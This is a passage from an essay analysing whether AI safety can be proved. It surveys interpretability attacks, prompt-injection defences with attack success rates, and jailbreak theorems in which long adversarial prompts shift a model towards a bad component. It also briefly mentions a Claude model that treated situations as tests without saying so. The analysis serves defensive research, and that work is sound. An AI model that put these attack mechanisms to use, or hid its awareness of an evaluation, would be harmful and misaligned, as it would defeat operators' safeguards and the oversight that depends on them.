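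Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for tracing circuits in the original model do not yet scale to frontier models, so researchers trace them in a replacement model. The trace is reliable only to the extent that the replacement matches the original. Researchers can correct the replacement's errors on one prompt, but this does not ensure that it will match the original on the next.

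To test such copies, Ladner and Althoff used five small open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 2B with 2.6 billion. They compared the 20 units most active on a sentence with the 20 most active after an attack reworded it. Their score is the number of units in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1. When the attack replaced one word with a synonym, the score in the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder was 0.27, or eight to nine shared units. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the score was 0.05, or about two shared units. GPT-2's transcoder scored higher, at 0.70 and 0.38.

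The most worrying example concerns a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment available online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active labels related to biology, and the attack removed all four. A safety reviewer who relied on the labels could have missed the reason for concern. However, the attack searched among vectors between those that the paraphrases produce, so the successful vector may not correspond to any real sentence. Some of the instability also comes from the model being explained. In the GPT-2 experiments, its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and when a model is this sensitive to wording, the labels in a faithful copy of it should change too.

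The paper's proofs concern how closely the copy matches the model. For one layer at a time, Ladner and Althoff take a box of vectors that contains the ones produced by the paraphrases. They then compute a number δ such that

for every vector in the box, no entry of the copy's output differs from the corresponding entry of the original by more than δ.

The box contains infinitely many vectors, so testing them one at a time cannot cover it. The verifier instead passes the whole box through the arithmetic of both networks, rounding outwards wherever it cannot compute the exact set. The true difference can therefore be smaller than δ but never larger. For a transcoder, this gives a proof about a dense feed-forward layer without anyone having to locate a function in it. It is a small example of the kind of checking that would be impossible if the argument from distributed encoding were correct.

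The bounds are not yet good enough to make the explanations dependable. In an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder, but the attacks also changed the model's own vectors by about that much. The bounds were worse in later layers, partly because the actual mismatches found by attacks were larger there. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 units active. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 units that they would stay on the list throughout the box.

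To extend the result to the whole model, we must show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the input box that the next proof covers. Ladner and Althoff have not shown this, and at layer 6 their box is about five times too small. Showing it would establish that the explanation is faithful near the chosen sentences, but someone would still have to prove that the model satisfies P on all of D. A replacement network might also have no unit for the feature that makes an output unsafe.

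### Training models that are easier to read

Another approach is to keep functions from spreading across the parameters during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many of them.

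Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models of similar ability. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model used that circuit for the task.

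The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow every multiplication in the circuit, but its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The explanation uses only nine of these, and the others might matter on text outside the task.

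Ordinary testing leaves many explanations of the same behaviour open. A second circuit shows how understanding the mechanism can add to such testing by leading researchers directly to inputs that break it. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did make that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

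A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. An interpretable weight can still contribute to several circuits.

The method currently takes far too much compute for the models people use. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Kimi K3 has roughly a hundred thousand times as many. They also trained sparse models to stand in for existing dense ones, with promising early results, but using a stand-in again requires proving that it matches the original.

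### Anthropic's shift away from full explanation

For several years, the most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to explain a model completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Two leading research teams have since moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026.

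Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the Anthropic team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team made this decision partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but also because developers have to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened and models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

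The shift is evidence that fully explaining a model is a slow and resource-intensive way to gain assurance, but not that no proof exists, because a proof about outputs does not require a full explanation. A persuasive explanation would also not be a proof until someone had bounded the effect of everything it left out.

Anthropic has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector of activations in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector but does not directly reward a truthful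 description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic now uses such tools in production monitors, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

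## Testing the argument from context-dependent attention

A critic who accepts that shared neurons don't rule out a proof can still argue that attention does, because the text determines how attention moves information. On this argument, what any part of a model does depends on the whole context, so a part that behaves well in a test may behave differently once somebody adds a sentence. Since nobody can test every context, the critic concludes that nobody can guarantee how the model will behave.

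### How one added token changes the weights

Write q for an attention layer's query at the current position, k_j and v_j for the key and value at position j, and d for the number of entries in a key. The layer gives each position a score,

s_j = (q · k_j) / √d,

where q · k_j means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights,

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)),

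and the output is the weighted average a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n.

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0. Their weights are proportional to e² (about 7.39) and e⁰ (1), which gives about 0.88 and 0.12. If a third token with a score of 4 is added, e⁴ is about 54.6, so the new token gets 0.87 of the weight and the other two get 0.12 and 0.02. The first token loses most of its influence, although its score is still 2. In a deep model such changes compound, because the output of one layer determines the queries and keys of the next. This is why people worry that text from a stranger's web page could weaken the influence of a safety instruction.

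### Depending on the input and having no bound

The critic is right that a test in one context does not settle what happens in another, but this is true of almost any program. Checking that a calculator gets 2 + 2 right does not show that it gets 3 + 5 right, yet engineers can prove that its circuit adds correctly. A language model is likewise one fixed function M. Its attention weights change with the text, but the rule for computing them stays the same.

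Some facts about attention hold in every context. Because the attention weights are positive and add up to one, the output is always a weighted average of the values. If the first entry of every value vector lies between −1 and 1, then so does the first entry of the output. We can also bound the influence of a single token. If all scores lie between −2 and 2, then in a context of 1,000 tokens no token can receive more than about 5% of the weight or less than about 0.002%.

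These bounds are crude, and bounding one layer is far from proving that the system satisfies a policy. But they show that something can depend on the whole context and still be bounded over all contexts.

### Young's argument from token equality

*Token Democracy* (Young, 2025) makes a more specific objection. The model receives the operator's safety instructions and the user's text as one sequence, and processes all of it with the same embedding table, attention formula and feed-forward networks. The architecture itself does not rank tokens by role, so an instruction to refuse harmful requests competes with every other token for influence. Training can make the model favour the instruction, but Young argues that this produces only a preference, not a constraint.

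This accurately describes the standard transformer, and there is good evidence that the problem is real. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models attribute text to a source based on its style rather than its label. Attacks on frontier models succeeded 60% of the time when the text imitated the model's own reasoning, and almost never without that imitation.

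Young also states a theorem. Let I be a safety instruction, U a harmless user input and B any behaviour, however harmful. The theorem says that some hostile input A exists for which

Pr(B | A) > Pr(B | I followed by U),

and that a long enough A can make the difference arbitrarily large. Young puts the supporting argument under the heading "Conjecture", says that it is not a formal proof, and claims only that override is possible, not that it is inevitable.

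The inequality does not establish even that much, because its left-hand side omits the safety instruction I. It compares a hostile prompt A without the instruction to a harmless prompt with it, so it could hold even for a model that always obeys the instruction when it is present. An operator who always puts I at the start needs to know Pr(B | I followed by A).

Restoring the instruction would not make the claim true of every transformer. The model that answers every request with "No" assigns each behaviour the same probability on every input, so no input can raise it. (Two probabilities also cannot differ by more than one, so the difference is never arbitrarily large.)

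Young's supporting argument relies on transformers being universal approximators, meaning that for a very wide range of functions from text to text, some choice of parameters approximates the function closely. The approximation theorem applies to transformers as a family. It does not imply that clever prompts can elicit every possible behavior from a deployed model, which has one particular choice of parameters.

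Tokens that go through the same computation can also differ in how much influence they have. In the example above, one formula gave one of the three tokens 0.87 of the weight and another 0.02. Some tokens can even have no influence on the others. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes a lemma showing how to build a transformer layer that ignores positions carrying a special marker. Extra entries in the queries and keys reduce the exponentiated score of a marked position to zero, so its content does not affect the layer's output at other positions.

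### Telling instructions from data by their content

A marker of this kind protects a system only if attackers cannot forge or remove it. A filter that receives only tokens cannot distinguish the operator from a stranger who sends exactly the same tokens. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore argues that attackers can in principle forge any separation a model learns from content alone, though it accepts that the separation may hold in practice.

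Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer an impossibility theorem. They want decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool to depend on what an untrusted text means, not on how its author encodes it. A request and its exact translation, for example, should get the same decision. Their theorem has three premises:

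- Untrusted text receives some attention weight at positions that influence these decisions.
- The model can identify the source of a text only from internal vectors, and the vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap.
- Each meaning has infinitely many encodings, or at least an astronomical number, and only finite training makes the model treat them alike.

The total variation distance (TV) measures the overlap in the second premise. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing a vector's source is (1 − TV)/2, or 5% at a TV of 0.9.

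The proof misapplies the third premise. Pant and colleagues correctly show that good behaviour on a finite set of training examples does not certify good behaviour on an encoding outside the set. They then conclude that the requirement fails on that encoding. But a requirement may hold without being certified, and there are ways to certify it other than training. The network that stores three features in two neurons can learn its code from finitely many examples, and a white-box verifier can still use the network's arithmetic to prove what it does on infinitely many inputs.

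The theorem gives good reason not to treat a good training record as a guarantee. It explicitly excludes systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block attention between the two with a hard mask, or rely on an outside program to authorise actions.

### Building the separation into the architecture

Several groups have tried to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in content that the model should only read. They label each piece of text with its source, using labels that attackers should not be able to write. The application attaches the labels, since it usually knows whether text came from the operator, the user or a web page.

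*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that each pair of entries (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "delete" then has a different vector in a document than in an instruction. Across six models, this raised a standard score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers left injected text unrotated, the model followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself helps.

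Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem requires, but its results suggest that this kind of separation is not enough. In the early layers of one ASIDE model, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy, yet the model still followed some instructions injected into the data.

Other designs change attention directly. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds learned gates that multiply a head's attention to each source by a number between 0 and 1, and softmax then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the three-token example, a gate of 0.01 on the third token would cut its weight from 0.87 to about 0.06. Each head has its own gates, so some heads can still pass on a web page's content while others mostly ignore it.

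To test the gates, Shilov and colleagues trained a language model to write injections. Its strongest versions succeeded on the following shares of goals that they had not seen in training:

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign (fine-tuning) | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

This is a large improvement, but it does not make the models immune to attack. When attackers could also read the weights of GPT-OSS-20B, they still reached a 50% success rate against the gated version, using about three times as much computation as against the ungated one. The gates can also make a model less useful. On one benchmark for agents, the share of tasks that Llama completed fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite evaluation can establish security, because attackers can adapt to a defence after seeing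 it.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) report near-zero attack success on four datasets in *Origin Is All You Need* and say their design provides a guarantee at the architectural level. They add a learned number, or bias, to each attention score, depending on the sources of the two tokens involved. For untrusted text, the bias starts strongly negative, but it is finite and training can change it. A bias of −10 would reduce the third token's weight in our example to about 0.0003, and a score ten points higher would cancel the reduction. Zhang and colleagues do not prove a limit on the influence that untrusted text still has.

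Their training method also has a practical problem. In the injection examples, they labelled the hostile sentence untrusted and the surrounding document permitted. An application that fetches a web page does not know which sentence is hostile, so it would have to label the whole page untrusted. If the model then ignored untrusted text, it could not summarise the page.

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) ranks sources by trust, from the system prompt at the top to web pages at the bottom. It then applies a hard mask, which sets to exactly zero the attention weight that any position gives to a less trusted one. It proves that, under this mask, the final vector at a trusted position does not depend on less trusted tokens.

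The proof works layer by layer. Before the first layer, each position's vector comes only from its own token. Suppose that, after some layer, no position carries information from tokens less trusted than its own. The next feed-forward network and skip connection treat each position separately, so they cannot add any. Attention draws only on positions of equal or higher trust, and by assumption those carry no information from less trusted tokens either. The property therefore holds after every layer, for any parameters and any text. The mask applies whatever the attention scores are, so the proof holds even though attention depends on the context.

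The theorem's guarantee covers only the vectors at trusted positions, which may not include the reply. If the mask gives the reply the same trust level as the system prompt, the reply cannot depend on the user's question, and Pant and colleagues rightly call a model that gives no weight to user input functionally useless. If the mask gives the reply the trust level of a web page, the reply can use the page, but the guarantee no longer covers it against an injection in that page. A hard mask is therefore most useful for decisions that a system can make without reading the untrusted text, such as which tools a user's request requires.

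### In-context learning and the number of mistakes

A model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same, which is called in-context learning. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make in this setting when it answers a restricted request.

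Spelda and Stritecky treat the reply as a guessing game. At each step, a learner guesses whether a candidate token belongs to the safest reply, then finds out whether it was right. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed, whichever reply is safest. Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor if the randomised exponential time hypothesis is true. Roughly, the hypothesis is that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that use random choices. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that a model's alignment can be unpredictable until someone generates and inspects the reply.

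Their result applies to users who can reach the model only through prompts and who know the safe replies only through a table showing whether a given token belongs to a given reply, so it does not apply to people who already know the safe reply. In a small demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky added a document containing the preferred answer to the prompt and correctly predicted how four models' replies would begin.

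Even where the conditions hold, the inapproximability result is a much weaker objection to a guarantee than it sounds, because a guarantee needs an upper limit on mistakes, not a close estimate. An upper limit is easy to find for the best learner. If the learner always guesses with the majority of the safe replies still possible, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a million safe replies it can make at most 19 mistakes. An actual language model may do worse than the best learner, so even the exact Littlestone dimension would not limit its mistakes. The definition of a mistake is also strict, since a good refusal in different words would count as several mistakes.

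Spelda and Stritecky think the difficulty of prediction may be good for safety, because attackers with the same access face it too. They call this safety symmetry. The symmetry fails when attackers know more than auditors, for example when a malicious annotator has taught the model to give unsafe replies after a secret trigger word. Publishing the preferred replies for democratic oversight would also help attackers, so Spelda and Stritecky suggest using the public's preferences to write a second, private set.

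The protection seems weak in practice, because an attacker can keep trying until something works without first estimating the number of mistakes. The attacker that had a 97% success rate against GPT-OSS-20B had access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. Their result concerns how hard failures are to predict, while Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns whether prompts that cause failures exist.

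### What attention costs a prover

Attention makes proofs harder because bounds on its output loosen as the inputs are allowed to vary. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which a verifier takes one text, lets the vector for each word move by up to a distance r, and tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same. The verifier then looks for the largest r at which the proof succeeds.

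In the two-token example, the range of possible attention weights widens as r grows. With scores of exactly 2 and 0, the first token has a weight of 0.88. If each score can move by 0.1, the weight lies between 0.86 and 0.90. If each can move by 1, it lies between 0.50 and 0.98. If each can move by 3, it lies between 0.02 and more than 0.99, so the verifier cannot determine which token dominates.

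Better methods can remove some of this looseness. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) starts from sound ranges for the scores and solves the softmax step exactly, so this step adds no further error. Its bounds on the values and later layers are still loose.

Longer texts make matters worse. For a single attention head, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives a bound of the form

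change in output ≤ √n × c × r,

where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. If c and r stay the same, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 makes the bound ten times weaker. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) derives a bound for replacing whole tokens, which grows with the square root of the number replaced. It also contains a term that grows in proportion to the length of the text and the size of the query and key parameters. The true change may be far smaller than either bound, but a prover can rely only on what the bound allows.

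All these results start from a particular text and allow limited changes to it. A guarantee over all of V^C has no such starting point, because any token may be replaced by any other. The output of attention is still an average of the values, but that alone puts little limit on what the model will write. To prove more, a verifier has to divide the inputs into many smaller sets or use a property, such as a hard mask, that holds whatever the attention scores are.

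## Testing the theorems on prompts that defeat any alignment

Young claimed without proof that some hostile prompt can override any safety instruction. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a precise version of the claim for models that meet certain conditions. They concluded that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back.

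### A model as a mixture of two components

In Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, a scoring function B gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. For a model with probability distribution P over texts, the behaviour expectation after a prompt s, written B_P(s), is the average score of the next sentence the model would write. An aligned model starts with an expectation near 1, and an attacker looks for a prompt that makes it negative.

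The framework then splits P into two parts:

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good.

P_bad is an ill-behaved component, P_good is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P_bad before anyone enters a prompt. The idea is that a model learns from many sources, some polite and some abusive, so its distribution is a weighted sum of theirs. P_bad combines the distributions of the abusive sources, and alignment training makes α small.

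β measures how differently the two components write. When P_bad writes a text, each sentence has a ratio of its probability under P_bad to its probability under P_good. The components are β-distinguishable if the average natural logarithm of this ratio is above β at every point in the text, however long it gets. At β = 1, a typical sentence from the ill-behaved component is at least 2.7 times as probable under that component as under the other.

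Now suppose that P_bad has a behaviour expectation of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. The theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt s such that

B_P(s) < γ + ε,

with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds about seven sentences to this prompt at β = 1.

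### The proof as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising the odds of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Here the evidence is the text so far, and the hypothesis is that P_bad is writing it. The odds start at α to 1 − α. After a text s they are

α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s).

The formula follows from splitting P into two parts and applying the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the model reasons this way. If s is far more probable under P_bad than under the other part, most of the weight moves to P_bad, and the next sentence will probably come from P_bad.

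Such a text exists. By the definition of β, the logarithm of P_bad(s)/P_good(s) averages more than βn over texts of n sentences sampled from P_bad. At least one text must reach the average, so some text multiplies the odds in favor of P_bad by more than e^(βn). If n is large enough, that text brings the model's expectation within ε of P_bad's expectation, which is at most γ.

Wolf and colleagues give a simpler bound in their slides, for replies that are either good or bad. If P_bad never gives a good reply, and |s| is the number of sentences in the prompt, then

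share of good replies < 1/(1 + e^(β|s| − ln(1/α))).

Take α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 1. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the bound falls to one half at about 14 sentences:

| Sentences in the prompt | Upper bound on good replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 14 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

These figures apply to the prompt that the proof selects. Fourteen sentences about gardening would probably shift the odds toward good behaviour. An operator who limits users to ten sentences also cannot promise 98% good replies, because the bound is an upper limit on good behaviour and a different ten-sentence prompt might produce more bad replies.

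With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three common defences. A safety preamble in the system prompt raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies also count as evidence for P_good, so the attacker needs more text in total. If the operator draws n replies and returns the best one, the required length grows by ln(n)/β, or about seven sentences for a thousand replies at β = 1.

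The result about choosing the best reply is consistent with the earlier example of a judge that screens every output. The operator in the theorem has to return one of the n replies even if all of them are bad, but the judge can discard them and send a stock reply.

### The premises

The theorem depends on the following premises:

- The model contains a component with fixed weight α > 0 that behaves badly after every prompt.
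- That component stays distinguishable from the rest of the model.
- The attacker's prompt fits into the context window and within any limit the operator sets.
- The reply comes from the model's own distribution, with fixed weights, and nothing outside the model can block it.
- Every sentence has a correct score for the behaviour in question.

The result depends mostly on the premise about a persistently bad component. This premise is stronger than the paper's abstract suggests, where the result covers "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". If a model writes a rude sentence with probability one in a million at every step, whatever came before, then rudeness has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely.

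The theorem does not apply to this model because the required split does not exist. P_bad would have to keep producing rude sentences, but the model's probability of writing a text full of them shrinks exponentially with the text's length. Since α · P_bad can never exceed P, no fixed positive α works for texts of every length. The model violates the strict guarantee "never write a rude sentence", but it satisfies the probabilistic guarantee on every input, with ε equal to one in a million for the next sentence.

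The theorem therefore has a lot of force if a real model's failures come from a persistent mode, such as an abusive character that the model can keep up for pages, but little if they are isolated slips. Such a mode is plausible in models trained on large amounts of abusive text, though that does not prove that any given model has the components the theorem requires.

Denying distinguishability helps a defender much less. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, in which the gap between the components slowly shrinks as the text grows. If the gap vanishes after a bad prompt, P_good then produces the same kind of text as P_bad, so the model behaves badly anyway.

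The theorem also covers only the next sentence. One rude sentence fully violates a rule against rudeness, but one sentence of dangerous instructions may fall well short of a usable set. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change the values of α and β.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how the request is made. The attacker may change only the query. They prove that under their assumptions safety training cannot prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past that training. One assumption is that safety training does not eliminate the harmful replies a model learned earlier. They support it with experiments that drew such replies from aligned models of the time. The experiments are good evidence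 about those models, but they don't show whether another training method could remove the replies. The paper also proposes a change to the training objective that made models safer than the standard objective did on two sets of tests.

### Experiments on Llama and Gemma models

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody knows how to extract a model's true components, so they used stand-ins. For P_good they used the chat model itself, and for P_bad they trained a copy to display the negative side of a trait. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, so a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million.

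Across the experiments, β ranged from 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) from 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. Even so, text from the ill-behaved copy made the chat model misbehave within a few sentences, close to the three the fitted curve predicted. A default safety preamble delayed this by about one sentence.

The speed of the change fits the theory well. The measured β is weaker evidence, because Wolf and colleagues trained the copy to behave differently, and that training partly explains a large gap. The traits were also fairly mild (the other was opposition to immigration), and developers probably train much harder against serious harms.

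A more worrying finding for developers is that the estimated β was only about a fifth as large in the version of the model without alignment training. Alignment training may therefore make a bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out, since the required prompt gets shorter as β grows. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested whether language models update as a Bayesian learner would. They derived the curve that a perfect Bayesian learner would follow as it saw more examples of a task in its context, then compared it with three curves not based on Bayesian theory. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points from small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest best. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters,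 all four curves fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They therefore do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to act as an assistant. Tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still returned in long contexts. In the theorem's terms, tuning reduced α without removing the component.

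This may not hold for all training. In the small models, light fine-tuning mostly changed the model's starting weight for each task, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed more of what the model had learned about each task. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation compared with the training before it. No result here shows that α must stay above zero no matter how a developer trains the model.

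### Softmax and the ways around it

People often defend the premise that α is positive by pointing to softmax, which gives every token a positive probability (full support). A plain softmax model, sampled in exact arithmetic, can therefore produce every reply within the length limit, including every forbidden one.

Full support is a weak property, though. The model that answers every request with "No" has it too, since every other token scores 1,000 below the top and has a small but nonzero probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Full support makes each forbidden reply possible, but it does not guarantee a component that behaves badly after every prompt. It may not even hold on real hardware, because in the common 32-bit number format a probability rounds to zero once the token's score is more than about 104 below the highest.

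Some sampling methods also remove full support by design. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both delete the third token, and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible reply.

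These methods rule out unlikely replies after a given prompt, but a different prompt can make the same replies likely. Wolf and colleagues point out that their prompts still work under greedy and nucleus sampling, because the prompts shift the whole model towards P_bad. In the example with α = 10⁻⁶, the ill-behaved component has about 99.8% of the weight after 20 sentences. Good replies are rare by then, so truncation is more likely to delete them.

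Constrained decoding is different because its rule does not depend on the probability the model assigns to a token. Before each draw, a program finds the tokens that would break a fixed rule and sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. If the rule is that the reply must never contain a certain password, the program blocks any token that would complete the password. The password then has probability zero after every prompt, so no component of the deployed system can emit it, and the theorem does not apply.

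A bank could go further and restrict its assistant to a list of 50 replies that its staff have approved. The assistant might still pick an unhelpful one, but no prompt, however long, could make it write anything outside that list. Constrained decoding requires a policy that a program can check while the model is still writing the reply, and nobody has such a program for "never help cause harm".

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

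Apostol Vassilev (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A guardrail here is any rule, filter or classifier that decides which prompts a system will process. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST's record of it links to a preprint of the same title with the full proofs.

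The preprint defines a checker as a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. Its main theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement related to the operator's policy that the checker can never accept. Vassilev infers that some hostile prompts will evade any policy.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where n is a fixed large number and x is a prompt that the policy blocks. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

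If the checker could accept this statement for some x, someone could write a program that searches the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which the checker accepts the statement. If n is a million, writing n takes 20 bits, and if the rest of the code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. It would print x even though the checker had confirmed that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so. This contradiction means the checker never accepts the statement for any x.

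The mathematics is sound for a checker of this kind, but the conclusion about hostile prompts does not follow. The statement the checker cannot accept is about how short a program can output x, and so how far x can be compressed. Whether the policy forbids x is a separate question, and the proof takes x from the blocked prompts to begin with. The search program has to identify the blocked prompts to search through them, so the proof assumes a program that already recognises every prompt the policy forbids.

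The theorem applies even to guards that no prompt can defeat. A guard that blocks everything is a finite set of guardrails with a single rule. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are true statements about their compressibility that its checker cannot accept. Vassilev could reply that this guard is not aligned, since the preprint defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking undesirable ones. But the theorem also applies to a ticket machine that accepts 50 listed requests and rejects all other text. That machine meets both halves of the definition, and no hostile prompt can defeat it.

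The order of the quantifiers also matters. "For every checker there is a truth it cannot accept" is a weaker claim than "there is one truth that no checker can accept". Similarly, even if every checker fails on some policy, an operator may have a checker that works for the one policy the operator cares about. To show that no checker could do the job, one needs a single policy on which every checker fails. Such policies exist, and one is the task of separating true from false statements of arithmetic, which Amer and colleagues discuss.

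Vassilev does fix the policy first, so the weaker order would rule out a perfect guard for that policy if the truth that escapes the checker were a prompt that gets past the guard. But that truth is not such a prompt, so the theorem does not settle whether such a guard exists.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose context windows are finite. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the fact that the checker does not accept this false statement as confirming the theorem. With finitely many prompts, an exact guard also exists in principle, because a program could contain the full list of forbidden prompts, although that list would be far too long to store.

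An informal argument alongside the proof is more convincing. People can express a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a filter that judges meaning will misread some of them. This doesn't prove impossibility, because a finite set of rules can cover infinitely many prompts, as the ticket machine's rules do. But it is a real problem for open-ended assistants, which have to accept almost any text and infer what the user wants.

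NIST presents the theorem as support for constant adversarial testing, updated guardrails and quick recovery from failures. That advice is reasonable even without the proof, because the leading models of 2026 refuse many harmful requests but remain vulnerable to some determined attackers.

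## Checking whether undecidability applies to the deployed system

Vassilev's proof is one of several attempts to derive limits on AI safety from theorems about what programs can compute. The best-known attempt starts from the halting problem. Its argument is valid for the systems its premises describe, but whether those include a deployed language model depends on the model's memory, its time limits and the question asked about it.

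### From halting to harm

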